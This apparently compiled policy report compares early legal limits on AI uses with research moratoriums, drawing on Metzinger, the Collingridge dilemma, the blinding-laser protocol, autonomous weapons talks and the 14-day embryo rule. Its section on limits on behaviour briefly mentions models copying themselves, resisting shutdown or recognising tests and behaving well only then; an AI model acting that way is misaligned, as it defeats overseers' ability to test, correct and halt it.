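# Supervising AI research through early legal and ethical limits, without a moratorium

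## What the proposal is and how it differs from a moratorium

The proposal is to let AI research continue under a supervising body, while lawmakers or professions ban in advance certain uses of abilities that AI systems do not yet have. The main alternative is a moratorium, which stops some of the research itself. Both are meant to address the worry that a dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has agreed on rules for it.

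Writers on AI policy use the following terms loosely, so this report defines them. An early limit is a legal or ethical boundary set before the relevant capability is available. A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A red line is a limit that prohibits a use or behaviour outright, whatever its benefits; other limits only attach conditions. The supervisor is the body that reviews, inspects or licenses research and can order changes to it. One of its tools is research review, in which a committee assesses a project before it starts or receives funding. A moratorium is a halt to a defined class of research or development until a set date or until some condition is met. A short moratorium is usually called a pause. A conditional pause is a halt that the parties agree to in advance and that begins only if a stated test result or event occurs.

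### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, a company starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and feeds it enormous amounts of text, code and images. The network predicts what comes next, and software adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. This stage runs for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The company then rewards the model for useful answers and for finishing tasks, to produce an assistant or an agent that can work through a long job by itself. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the rewards, but they do not program the model's capabilities directly and often learn what it can do only by trying it.

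Testing is a separate stage, in which staff and outside specialists set the model tasks and try to make it misbehave. Several companies have written down capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which extra duties begin, and they use the test results to decide whether a model has reached one. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who does this work inside the company, with access to models before release.

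Deployment means making a model available to users, and the first users are usually the company's own staff. This internal deployment can begin well before the public hears of the model, and staff may use it to write code for its successor. After public release, the company can still change or withdraw the model if it offers it over the internet and keeps the weights private. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies can't be recalled.

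A rule can apply at any of these stages. A law on how banks may use a model does not restrict training, while a ban on training prevents harmless uses as well as harmful ones.

### Forms of the proposal

The proposal seems to have no single founding text. *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, is one of the fuller versions and grew out of a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017. Metzinger asked political institutions for a "minimal but sufficient set of ethical and legal constraints" on the use and future development of AI, and for a standing, evidence-based process for revising them. Legislators can adopt a minimal set quickly because nobody claims it is complete, but the revision process is then needed to keep adding what it left out.

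Metzinger wanted the European Union to write its own charter immediately while starting work on a global one. He argued that safety standards for research protect people only if every country that invests in the research commits to them. Otherwise, companies would move the work to places with low standards and little political transparency, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He also wanted a code of conduct for researchers, but warned that following a code is no substitute for ethical reasoning.

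Metzinger doubted that existing institutions could do the revising. He thought political oversight had already fallen far behind the technology, and that the EU should therefore fund new structures that respond faster. His example was the Governance Coordination Committee, proposed by the scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach. Each fast-moving technology would have its own committee to gather information, give early warning, monitor developments and compare practice between countries. The committee's influence would depend on its reputation as an honest broker. Metzinger did not describe any power to order a laboratory to change course, so the committee would provide information to a supervisor rather than supervise research itself.

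Metzinger's charter would still ban all research into offensive autonomous weapons on EU territory, but would publicly fund research on how much autonomy would be acceptable in purely defensive systems. He thought it would be intellectually dishonest to assume that most of his goals were achievable in any realistic time, and he singled out seven of his fifteen recommendations as especially doubtful. The seven include the global charter and both of his research bans, but not the European charter or the researchers' code. By his estimate, regional limits are therefore more politically achievable than bans on research.

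Research review has older roots in the committees that universities use to vet medical and social studies. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They listed regulating research and relinquishing it as separate families of response, which matches the division between supervision and a lasting moratorium. Under regulation they described several boards, which differ a good deal in what triggers them and how much power they have.

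Yampolskiy had proposed boards, modelled on those at universities, to review projects that might lead to AGI. The boards would encourage safety work and choose from measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to partial or complete bans. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a law that would send projects in dangerous fields to a federal catastrophic risks board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty, which Sotala and Yampolskiy thought was possibly the most detailed plan. If a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another line of research, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring for abuse and some oversight of scientific publications.

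Wilson's threshold of reasonable concern is much easier to meet than Posner's threshold of undue risk to human survival. Wilson's experts would also judge a whole field, while Posner's board would judge one project at a time. Wilson's treaty would thus set up supervision that includes the power to declare a moratorium.

The survey also records an objection from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who pointed out that attempts to draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI had failed, which leaves a board unsure which projects it should oversee. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that developers who privately think the rules are a nuisance may follow only the letter of them, so a board needs support from the people it regulates as well as from governments. A single country outside the system could also defeat it. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favored regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race would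 be one of the worst outcomes, but they left open which form of regulation works best.

A third version keeps the limits but drops the supervision of research. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the proposed six-month pause in a public online conversation in April 2023. LeCun favoured regulating products that reach people but saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought that would only reduce the knowledge available for making the technology better and safer. Ng has also argued for regulating applications rather than the general technology behind them. On this view, a medical product that contains a model should meet medical rules, but the laboratory that trained the model should not be accountable to anyone for training it.

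Eight years earlier, Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected more regulation of AI applications with a major effect on society, but thought such rules would probably not carry over to basic research on AGI. They described this as a gap in regulation, whereas LeCun and Ng's proposal is designed to leave basic research free of such rules.

### What the moratorium proposals ask

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints the central request. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could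 not arrange this quickly. The signatories stated that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it.

The letter called for a pause of at least six months and set no condition for ending it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard is stricter than the OECD's AI principles, which the letter cites in a footnote as legal precedent. Those principles require that systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk", a test that a system could pass while still leaving reasonable doubt about its safety. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) concedes that the signatories did not all want exactly the same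 thing. No laboratory carried out the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's next statement, of October 2025, dropped the date. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the preamble, which uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

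This scope is narrower than that of the 2023 letter in one way, since a company could keep training larger models as long as it was not developing superintelligence. But nobody can tell from a training plan whether the result will outperform all humans, whereas an inspector can at least count computation. The conditions for ending the prohibition are also vaguer, because the statement names no body to decide when consensus exists and sets no level for public support. thezvi reported the institute's own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A similar poll could settle whether public support is sufficient if someone fixed the question and the percentage required. Researchers have since drafted a treaty to supply the missing mechanisms, and in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that also target superintelligence.

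The Rome Declaration of July 2026, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), asks for less. It covers both AI and nuclear weapons. More than 200 people took part in the assembly near Rome that adopted it, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons researchers and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). The participants declared that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement without "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

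The prohibition covers only one kind of development and has no fixed length. It applies for as long as the means of monitoring and halting that development are absent, so a laboratory that could demonstrate them would comply from the first day. Elsewhere in the declaration, the participants ask governments, companies and international organisations to "enable" a coordinated slowdown of frontier development by setting up shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluations. They are asking for the ability to slow development, and they leave open whether anyone should use it. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing automated AI development. Clarke called that request vague.

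### The two instruments on one invented capability

Suppose an AI model could tell from an ordinary video call whether a person was lying, and was right nineteen times in twenty. Call this capability lie reading. It would help a fraud investigator, but it would help a secret police force at least as much, and it would wrongly flag one honest person in twenty as a liar. Suppose also that no such model exists yet and a government wants to act now.

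| | Early limit | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use: police, employers and border officers may not judge anyone by lie reading | Research: no laboratory may train a system to read lies |
| Default | Every other use stays lawful unless a rule forbids it | The research stays unlawful until the moratorium ends |
| When it bites | When somebody could first use lie reading | On the day it takes effect, before anyone knows whether lie reading is feasible |
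| How long it lasts | Without an end date, though legislators can revise it | Until a date such as 2035, or until a condition holds, such as an agreed error rate |
| What an inspector checks | Interview rooms, hiring software, purchasing records | Research plans, training data, training runs |

The table shows the pure cases, but a supervisor blurs the difference between them on several rows, most clearly the default. If the supervisor only inspects, a laboratory may work on lie reading until somebody objects. If the supervisor grants licences, the laboratory must wait for permission, and during the wait it is in the same position as under a moratorium. Posner's board would require a licence for every project in a dangerous field. It differs from a moratorium because it decides case by case and can approve a project the following month.

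The limit on police use of AI to read lies may constrain nobody for years, but a supervisor has work from the start, because someone must notice when a model can read lies. A laboratory can only find out by testing the model on people, presumably volunteers, and such a test is already a use. A limit with no exception for testing would stop the supervisor from learning whether the limit had begun to matter.

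A moratorium could last longer than a legal limit, even though the word suggests something brief. Some moratoriums are short, such as a six-month pause, but a prohibition that stays in force until scientists reach consensus could outlast the people who signed it. A legislature can amend a rule against lie detection in job interviews at its next session.

The last row is the hardest. Users of lie reading would be numerous and scattered, and an inspector would learn of most breaches from complaints. Laboratories are fewer, and the largest training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, which seems to favour the moratorium. But a small team might achieve lie reading without a large run, by giving an existing model some extra training on recorded interviews. A limit on computation, like the one the Future of Life Institute had in mind in 2023, would miss that team. The capability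 might also emerge unplanned in a general model trained on millions of hours of video. A rule against training a system for the purpose of reading lies does not cover that case, because nobody had that purpose. A limit on computation might cover it, but would also stop everything else the general model could do.

### Mixed cases

Metzinger supports both early limits and a moratorium, but for different targets. In the same charter, he asks for minimal, revisable constraints and for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at synthetic phenomenology (conscious experience in an artificial system) or "indirectly and knowingly risks" it. The ban is broader than the invented rule on lie reading, since a laboratory that knew its research carried this risk would break the ban even if creating conscious experience was not its aim.

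Metzinger argues that a system with conscious experience might suffer, and that because software is easy to copy, one such system could become a vast number. Science has no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that holds regardless of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk. He considers it unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude, and concludes that the research should stop. The step from "incalculable" to "unethical" is the easiest to attack, because early research on almost any powerful technology carries risks that nobody can calculate. His conclusion therefore depends on the size of the possible harm, which a reader who thinks machine consciousness impossible will put at zero.

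If lie reading does harm, it does so when a police officer relies on it, so a limit on use can prevent that harm. If a system can suffer, the harm begins as soon as somebody runs it in the laboratory, and no later rule about customers or products can prevent it. A reader who accepts these premises therefore has good reason to want supervision of research on lie reading but a halt to research on systems that could suffer.

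The ban is still difficult to apply. Metzinger gives a date, 2050, but he also writes that humanity should not take the risk until it understands consciousness and suffering much more deeply, which may happen before 2050 or not by then. He also wants public funding for research on computational models of conscious experience, so a supervisor would have to distinguish that research from work that risks creating consciousness. Metzinger gives some guidance in a footnote, which counts work that combines neuroscience and AI to foster machine consciousness as forbidden and cites published articles as examples. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) starts from Metzinger's position and arrives at a narrower rule, with no date, that nobody should intentionally build conscious AI until its promises and perils are clearer. This rule is easier to obey,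 but it does not cover developers who know their work might create conscious AI and continue for other reasons.

The Rome Declaration combines the instruments. The participants of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly hold that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This is a red line on use with no end date, and it does not restrict research. The clause on recursive self-improvement is harder to classify, because a company that uses its newest model to design the next one is both using a model and doing research. The distinction that LeCun and Ng drew between applications and research therefore doesn't resolve the case. The company may have no product or outside users at that point. An inspector checking whether the company could monitor and halt the process would have to do so during internal deployment, before the automated work began.

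## Deciding when to set the limit

The best-known account of the timing problem comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify controlling it. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

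*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but change is very difficult. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) describes a British Royal Commission that studied the risks of motor cars in 1906. It decided that the main risk was the dust they threw up, so a law based on its findings would presumably have dealt with dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

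A technology becomes harder to control as other things come to depend on it, because changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Knowledge of a technology's effects also comes late because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects show only once people have built it into products and used it on a large scale. Widespread use therefore reveals the harm but also creates users who will resist a limit.

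### Preferring decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and he advised people to choose decisions they could easily correct, where they could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it did much damage. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate errors, and managing entrenchment. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

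A limit is also a decision, so the same test applies to it. Legislators can usually amend a limit on use easily, but some mistakes in it are harder to discover than others. People will complain if they suffer from a danger the limit misses, but hardly anyone will notice if it blocks harmless work, because the useful product never appears. Such a block could last for decades. A supervisor can make these mistakes easier to find by keeping a record of the projects it turned away and reviewing them after a few years.

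Croy objected that the advice needs the forecasts that Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to buy. But in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or the damage that monitoring would prevent. If people knew nothing about the future, Croy argued, they might as well choose at random. He thought that with most technologies, people are somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, for example, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. Croy therefore asked only that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue.

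His objection seems right, and it makes the advice more usable. Lie reading is a hypothetical ability to judge from a video call whether a person is lying. Someone drafting a limit on it already knows that the police would want it and that its errors would harm honest people, but can't know who else will use it.

### The case for each choice

The main argument for setting a limit early is that nobody yet has much to lose. No company has invested in the prohibited use, and no agency has trained staff to rely on it. An early limit can also hold for a long time, as the 14-day rule on growing human embryos in the laboratory did.

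The best reply is that people with nothing to lose may not care enough to act. Sweden and Switzerland found this out in 1986, when they asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states opposed the wording, and that most others knew nothing of the research and thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden then raised the matter twice at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

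People who favour waiting argue that legislators acting on poor information may ban the wrong thing or block harmless research. As an example of the second risk, Chesterman writes that American stem cell researchers fell behind those in other countries after the United States restricted their work in 2001. Drafters can also leave out what matters most, as the EU nearly did with general-purpose models, which it added to its AI Act only late in the negotiations.

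Part of the reply is that the stem cell restrictions applied to research, whereas a limit on use leaves research alone and so does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken. Another part is the precautionary principle, which Chesterman quotes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics object that precautions can also do harm, so a strict version of the principle would forbid them too. Limiting the principle to cost-effective measures partly answers this objection, but it also brings back the need for an estimate.

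Waiting is much less useful when the objection is moral. Chesterman points out that opponents of autonomous weapons reject cost-benefit analysis and hold that a human must take responsibility for a decision to kill. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said of such decisions in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026): "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." A legislator who agrees with her would learn little from ten more years of accident statistics, although waiting may still improve the wording of the limit.

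### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a legislature could today ban police, employers and border officers from using lie reading. Because nobody has seen the capability in use, the ban has a 0.4 probability of missing the real danger, which might turn out to be insurers questioning people about their claims. If the legislature waits until lie reading exists, that probability falls to 0.1. By then, however, its users and sellers may be strong enough to stop any ban. Call the probability of this *e*, for entrenchment.

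Waiting fails if the ban cannot pass, or if it passes and still misses the danger. The probability of failure is

*e* + 0.1 × (1 − *e*) = 0.1 + 0.9*e*

Acting now fails 40 per cent of the time. Waiting fails 28 per cent of the time when *e* is 0.2 and 55 per cent when *e* is 0.5. The two are equally likely to fail when *e* is one third, and acting now is better above that.

The calculation so far leaves out the harmless work that the early ban blocks. Let *c* be the value of that work, on a scale where the harm from a missed danger is 1. Assume for now that the later ban blocks no harmless work, because its drafters know what to exempt. The expected loss from acting now is then 0.4 + *c*, and acting now is better only if *e* is greater than (0.3 + *c*) / 0.9.

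| Harmless work blocked by the early ban (*c*) | Acting now is better if *e* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | never |

If the early ban blocks work worth 0.6 or more, waiting is at least as good as acting early, even when a later ban is certain to fail. Acting early compares slightly better if the later ban also blocks some harmless work. If the early ban blocks work worth 0.2 and the later one blocks work worth 0.1, the break-even value of *e* falls from 0.56 to 0.5.

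Collingridge's remedy makes a bigger difference. Suppose the legislature acts now and, if the ban misses the danger, tries again later with the same chance of success as a legislature that had waited. Both attempts fail with probability 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.9*e*). When *e* is one third, that is 16 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single attempt at either time. If the early ban blocks harmless work worth 0.2, and the later one again blocks none, the break-even value of *e* drops from 0.56 to about 0.26. It is therefore worth setting a limit much earlier if legislators can revise it.

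This assumes that a mistaken first ban does not make the second harder to pass. It might, if legislators think they have dealt with the problem or companies build their businesses around the uses the first ban left lawful.

Collingridge would probably have rejected this exercise, because he thought people make these decisions without knowing the probabilities. But a drafter can use the example without an exact value of *e*. The drafter can often find out who wants a capability, how much they have already spent and what else would serve their purpose. Two attempts to limit weapons suggest which of these matters most.

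### Blinding lasers

States adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* on 13 October 1995 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States must also take feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers, but the ban does not cover blindness that a lawful laser causes incidentally.

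The protocol does not restrict research on lasers or even the production of the banned weapons. Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, records that ten states wanted to ban production. Four opposed this, arguing that it would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used for measuring distance and marking targets.

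Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. Although the ban came early, the delegates had information about weapons that already existed. The ICRC had held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how the weapons worked, what they did to the eye and whether existing law already forbade them. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army planned to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away. Its developers had built and tested it some years before.

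These products helped the campaign, because government ministries could no longer dismiss the weapons as science fiction. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States had been the only state to oppose a protocol outright. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American systems in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. The Department of Defense reversed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened. On 12 October, the day before states adopted the protocol, the department announced that the Army had ended the rifle laser programme.

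The success thus came in a short period when people understood the harm but no army depended on the weapon. Sweden's attempts in the 1980s had come too early to win support, but they did not stop it from trying again. Similarly, in the worked example, a failed early attempt leaves the break-even value of *e* unchanged, as long as the legislature can try again later. With AI, the period between understanding the harm and depending on the technology may be much shorter. Years passed between the rifle laser's first tests and its planned purchase, whereas an AI company can start using a new model internally soon after training it.

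Some critics think the delegates banned the wrong thing. A contributor to the website Just Security found it understandable to wonder why the law forbids lasers that blind but allows lasers that kill. The ICRC had tried throughout the campaign to answer whether it is better to blind than to kill. It based its case on how severely sudden blindness affects victims and society, and on the likelihood that a small, portable weapon would spread widely.

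### Autonomous weapons

The same convention has produced no comparable rule on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. At the latest conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and to have a group of government experts report back in 2028. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

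Some of these weapons may already be in use. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as "already a reality". Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* say drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but are not widespread. KPBS reports that humans remain in control for now, though from far away. The accounts differ partly because states have not agreed on how much human involvement makes a weapon autonomous.

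This disagreement goes back to 2015, when Human Rights Watch's memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* urged states to follow the example of the laser protocol and said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied the same month that states were already using autonomous weapons. Either it was already too late for an early limit, as Crootof's claim implies, or states still had the chance to set one and did not take it.

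Timing alone does not explain the difference between the two cases. In December 2021, when only some prototypes had been used in combat, a majority of the convention's members wanted curbs on autonomous weapons. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that the United States and Russia were already opposed. This opposition came before the weapons were widely used, so existing users can't be its only cause.

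The convention's consensus rule, which lets a single state block an agreement, is also only a partial explanation. Human Rights Watch, in *UN* (2025), accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly exploiting it. But supporters of the laser protocol also expected to need consensus, and they got it once the United States changed its position. Whether a state blocks an agreement depends on what it would lose by it.

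Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons on twelve factors associated with successful bans, and found that only one, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The most important difference is probably military value. An army that gives up permanently blinding lasers can still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily and keeps all its other lasers. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any human and go where a soldier would not survive, so an army that gave them up would have no obvious substitute. A Pentagon spokesperson also argued, in TimesLIVE's *Nations meet at UN for 'killer robot' talks as regulation lags* (2025), that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones.

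The laser ban also had a clear boundary, because its drafters could define the forbidden weapon by what it was designed to do. An autonomous weapon may look the same as a remotely controlled one and differ in its software. Crootof therefore expected violations to be extremely hard to identify. A state willing to obey a ban has to consider that its rivals might cheat undetected.

Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons could transform warfare, but thought this made an early ban more urgent. A weapon's danger is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make the weapon's owners more willing to accept one. Human Rights Watch also recalled an argument that had helped to persuade armies in the 1990s, when supporters of a ban on blinding lasers argued that advanced states would lose their lead within 20 or 30 years and would then be better off if nobody had the weapons. The same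 reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons, which are cheap enough for armed groups and criminals to acquire, but so far it has not persuaded the states that are ahead.

The two cases suggest that *e* can depend more on a capability's value to its likely users than on how many users it has today. Entrenchment can begin with plans and budgets, before anyone has used the capability. If *e* is already high, it may be better to ask for less. Crootof thought that states might regulate what they would not prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 France proposed a document with both binding and non-binding parts. In the invented example, if *e* is 0.8, a legislature that waits for the full ban fails 82 per cent of the time. If a narrower ban had a 0.3 probability of missing the danger and a 0.3 probability of defeat, it would fail 51 per cent of the time.

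## Choosing what to limit and how to word it

Legislators who decide to act early still have to choose what to restrict: a use of the technology, a behaviour of the AI system, a capability, an input such as computing power, or a line of research. The choice affects what an inspector can check, how much harmless work the rule blocks, and how people will try to get around it. The invented example of lie reading can illustrate all five kinds of limit.

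### What a rule can restrict

A limit on use, such as a ban on police using lie-detection software, leaves research and all other uses free. Inspectors can check compliance through purchasing records, interview recordings and complaints. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target uses and their impact rather than a system's technical specification, and the prohibited practices in the EU AI Act are mostly limits of this kind. Such a rule is slow to become outdated because it does not depend on how the software works. Police could most easily evade it by relabelling the software, for example by buying it as "stress monitoring". An officer could also look at the score and then claim to have ignored it. The rule does little about criminals, or about harm that occurs before anyone uses the system.

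A limit on behaviour concerns what a system does without being asked, such as copying itself to another computer or resisting shutdown. The rule has to bind the company that runs the model, because a model cannot be fined. The evidence comes from logs and tests, and the company may keep improving the model as long as the behaviour does not occur. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well only then, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns. Loose wording can also weaken the limit. A White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) describes planned controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Read literally, that would cover a model that finds a shorter route to a file it was allowed to open, but not a break-in that the testers had predicted.

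A limit on a capability might, for example, ban building any model that can detect lies. That would deny the model to fraud investigators as well as secret police. Only testing can reveal a capability, and a poor result may mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The result can also go out of date, because developers can add abilities later through further training or by connecting the model to other tools. The Centre for Future Generations puts the cost of removing a model's safeguards by further training at as little as 200 dollars. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures lose their value once developers optimise for them, and that replacing each test that stops working treats a general problem as a local one. AI companies' own capability thresholds have the same difficulty, although they usually attach duties to a capability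 instead of banning it.

Inputs are easier to observe. Computing power is the usual choice, because an engineer can estimate it before training starts and a data centre can record it. A computing limit leaves all training below the threshold unrestricted, and developers evade it by finding ways to get the same capability with less computing power. Other inputs may suit a particular capability better. To train a system that detects lies, a team would probably need thousands of recorded interviews, each labelled as true or false, so a rule on compiling such recordings could cover a small team that a computing limit would miss. The rule would also hinder psychologists who study deception.

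Finally, a rule can forbid a line of research. To enforce it, an inspector would read grant applications, laboratory records and publications. The Centre for Future Generations wants policymakers to define some systems as too risky to develop at all, because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen even if the company never releases it. Limits on use don't address that risk. But the drafters must describe a system that nobody has built, and a laboratory can avoid the rule by redescribing its project, for example as a study of facial expression. Depending on its wording, such a rule can stop a whole field or only a small part of it, and the best-known example stops very little.

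### The 14-day rule

In 1978 the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain. IVF also gave researchers human embryos to study. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*, the committee weighed the benefits of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and the moral claim that embryos deserve special legal protection. In 1984 it recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

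The 14-day limit falls just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so the committee could treat the streak as the start of an individual's development. The biology suggested only roughly where to set the limit, and Warnock admitted that the exact number was arbitrary, though she denied that the committee had picked it at random. She wanted a limit that people could apply and inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

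Veitch reported in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that ministers offered members of Parliament a choice between allowing embryo experiments under strict limits and in effect banning the research. The members chose the limits, in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Scientists gave up research that was not yet possible and in return got secure permission for the work they could already do.

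The Act set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each project. Research on an embryo must stop when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* explains that the 14 days start when the process of creating the embryo begins. The Act does not count time in the freezer. Because the limit is a fixed number of days, inspectors do not have to judge every embryo under a microscope. The rule therefore allows supervised research up to day 14 and bans research after that, with no end date for the ban.

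For about 25 years no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough to break the rule. In 2016 two teams, one at Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped to stay within the limit. No federal statute required the New York team to stop; it was following scientific guidelines. Almost at once, people began calling for a longer limit, including one call for 21 days that BioEdge reported.

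In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work without setting a new time limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said that, where the public and the law supported such research, a specialised committee could decide whether a project justified the extra time.

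Britain has moved more slowly. In 2024 the HFEA recommended an extension. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported that this might improve understanding of miscarriage and genetic conditions. In July 2025 a health minister replied that the department had "no current plans" to change the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In a June 2026 debate, also on Parallel Parliament, a peer suggested changing the Act so that ministers could extend the limit by statutory instrument, without a new Act. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule, and more than 100 members of the public took part in a summit on it. The Council planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026.

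On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos specifically for research, which the law had previously forbidden. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that scientists may keep these embryos for at most 14 days and may not implant them. Although the senators were almost evenly divided on whether researchers should create embryos, the new law kept the 14-day limit that a British committee chose in 1984.

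#### Whether clarity or low cost made it last

Researchers had no means of breaking the 14-day rule between 1990 and 2016, so nobody can say whether they would have obeyed it if they could have broken it. The rule may still have hindered research. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that welcomes an extension, says the limit discourages even projects that only approach 14 days, because they have more trouble getting permission and funding.

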